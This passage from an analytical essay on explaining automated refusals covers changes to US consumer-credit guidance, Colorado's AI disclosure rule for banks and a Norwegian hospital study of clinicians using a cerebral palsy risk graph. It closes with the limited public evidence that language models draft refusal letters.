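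Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Holland & Knight (2025), another law firm, reported that the bureau would reissue guidance only if it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance.

The withdrawal removed the regulator's explicit warning but left the underlying rule in place. The official interpretation still requires accurate reasons and makes no exception for complex models. A lender that sent false reasons would take much the same legal risk as before, although it may now think the regulator is less likely to pursue it.

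The CFPB has since amended Regulation B. The core changes listed in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) do not concern refusal notices, but one of them limits how an applicant can use an explanation. The regulation no longer recognises claims based only on a neutral rule's unequal effect on a protected group. If a counterfactual explanation revealed that a different postcode would have brought approval, the applicant would, under the bureau's reading, have to show that the lender had intentionally used postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait.

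Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. They will also have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan or account, and provide a way to correct mistakes. This would help someone whose file lists a debt they have already repaid, but a customer whose data are correct would receive a long list with no indication of which items mattered.

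### Eighteen months with a hospital team

Legal rules govern what an organisation sends, but we can learn little from them about how people use an explanation at work. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* reports an 18-month study of a Norwegian team building software to predict cerebral palsy, a lifelong movement disorder, from three-minute videos of infants. The researchers interviewed developers, observed ten of the team's meetings and spent 73 hours with clinicians at a hospital. Three clinicians tried the system on nine infants.

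The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need. The clinicians couldn't say, even when they saw mock-ups, so the developers showed them predictions alone and waited for questions.

The first prediction, a 1% risk, matched the clinicians' opinion and drew little reaction. The second was also 1%, but this time the clinicians were slightly worried about the infant. One of them, called Hanne in the study, asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video, to find out if they were "thinking alike".

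The developers then watched the three clinicians disagree about another infant. One clinician replayed the same ten seconds until her colleagues saw what she saw, and hardly anyone described it in words. This gave the developers the idea for a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second window, so that clinicians could replay the worrying parts and judge for themselves.

The eighth infant was the hardest test. The system predicted a 76% risk, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. Hanne first wondered what she had missed. She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, and the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to watch the infant more closely.

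None of the clinicians asked for a technical account of the model, which surprised developers who had expected to need methods such as SHAP. One advantage of the graph over a written rationale is that it shows the model's own output for short pieces of the video, so nobody has to compose a reason. But it doesn't show what the model responded to within each piece. When the clinicians replayed one high-risk passage, they noticed a clenched fist. The model may have reacted to something else, and the researchers warn that clinicians could wrongly come to believe it reasons as they do. One way to check would be to hide the hand in the video and run the model again.

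The researchers interpret the graph using Miller's concept of evaluative AI, but the concept fits only loosely. The system gave a single risk figure and no evidence for or against other diagnoses. The clinicians also formed their own view first, because the hospital allowed the researchers to reveal each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on treatment.

That precaution protected the infants, but it also means the study can't show whether the system improves treatment decisions. Its evidence is about trust, and clinicians can trust a system that is wrong. Two of the paper's four authors were also informants, although the other two collected and analysed the data. One author, the hospital and the university may profit if the system reaches the market.

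A single case can still disprove the assumption that experts always want to know how a model works before they will use it. It can also suggest a method, since watching the clinicians revealed a need that asking them had not. It can't establish how many clinicians share that need, or whether loan officers, who have no video to replay, would share it.

### Language models in real refusals

Very little is public about the use of language models to write the reasons for real refusals. There seems to be no detailed public account from a lender, benefits agency or health care organisation, no public audit of refusal letters written this way, and no public complaint about one. The nearest documented use is Microsoft's supply-chain tool, which explains plans to the company's own staff. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used a language model to check the reasons benefit agencies gave, not to write them.

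This silence is only weak evidence that nobody does it. Refusal letters are private, and the European and federal American duties described here concern what a letter contains, not who drafted it. An applicant could receive a letter written by a language model and have no way of knowing. Colorado's disclosure rule may not help if the bank's ordinary scoring model makes the decision and a language model only puts the result into words.

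Auditing a lender's letters would not be technically difficult, because a lender that scores applications by computer already has the scored factors and the decision model to check them against. Checking whether the advice helped would take longer, because the auditor would have to follow people who reapplied and count how many had made the suggested change and were still refused.
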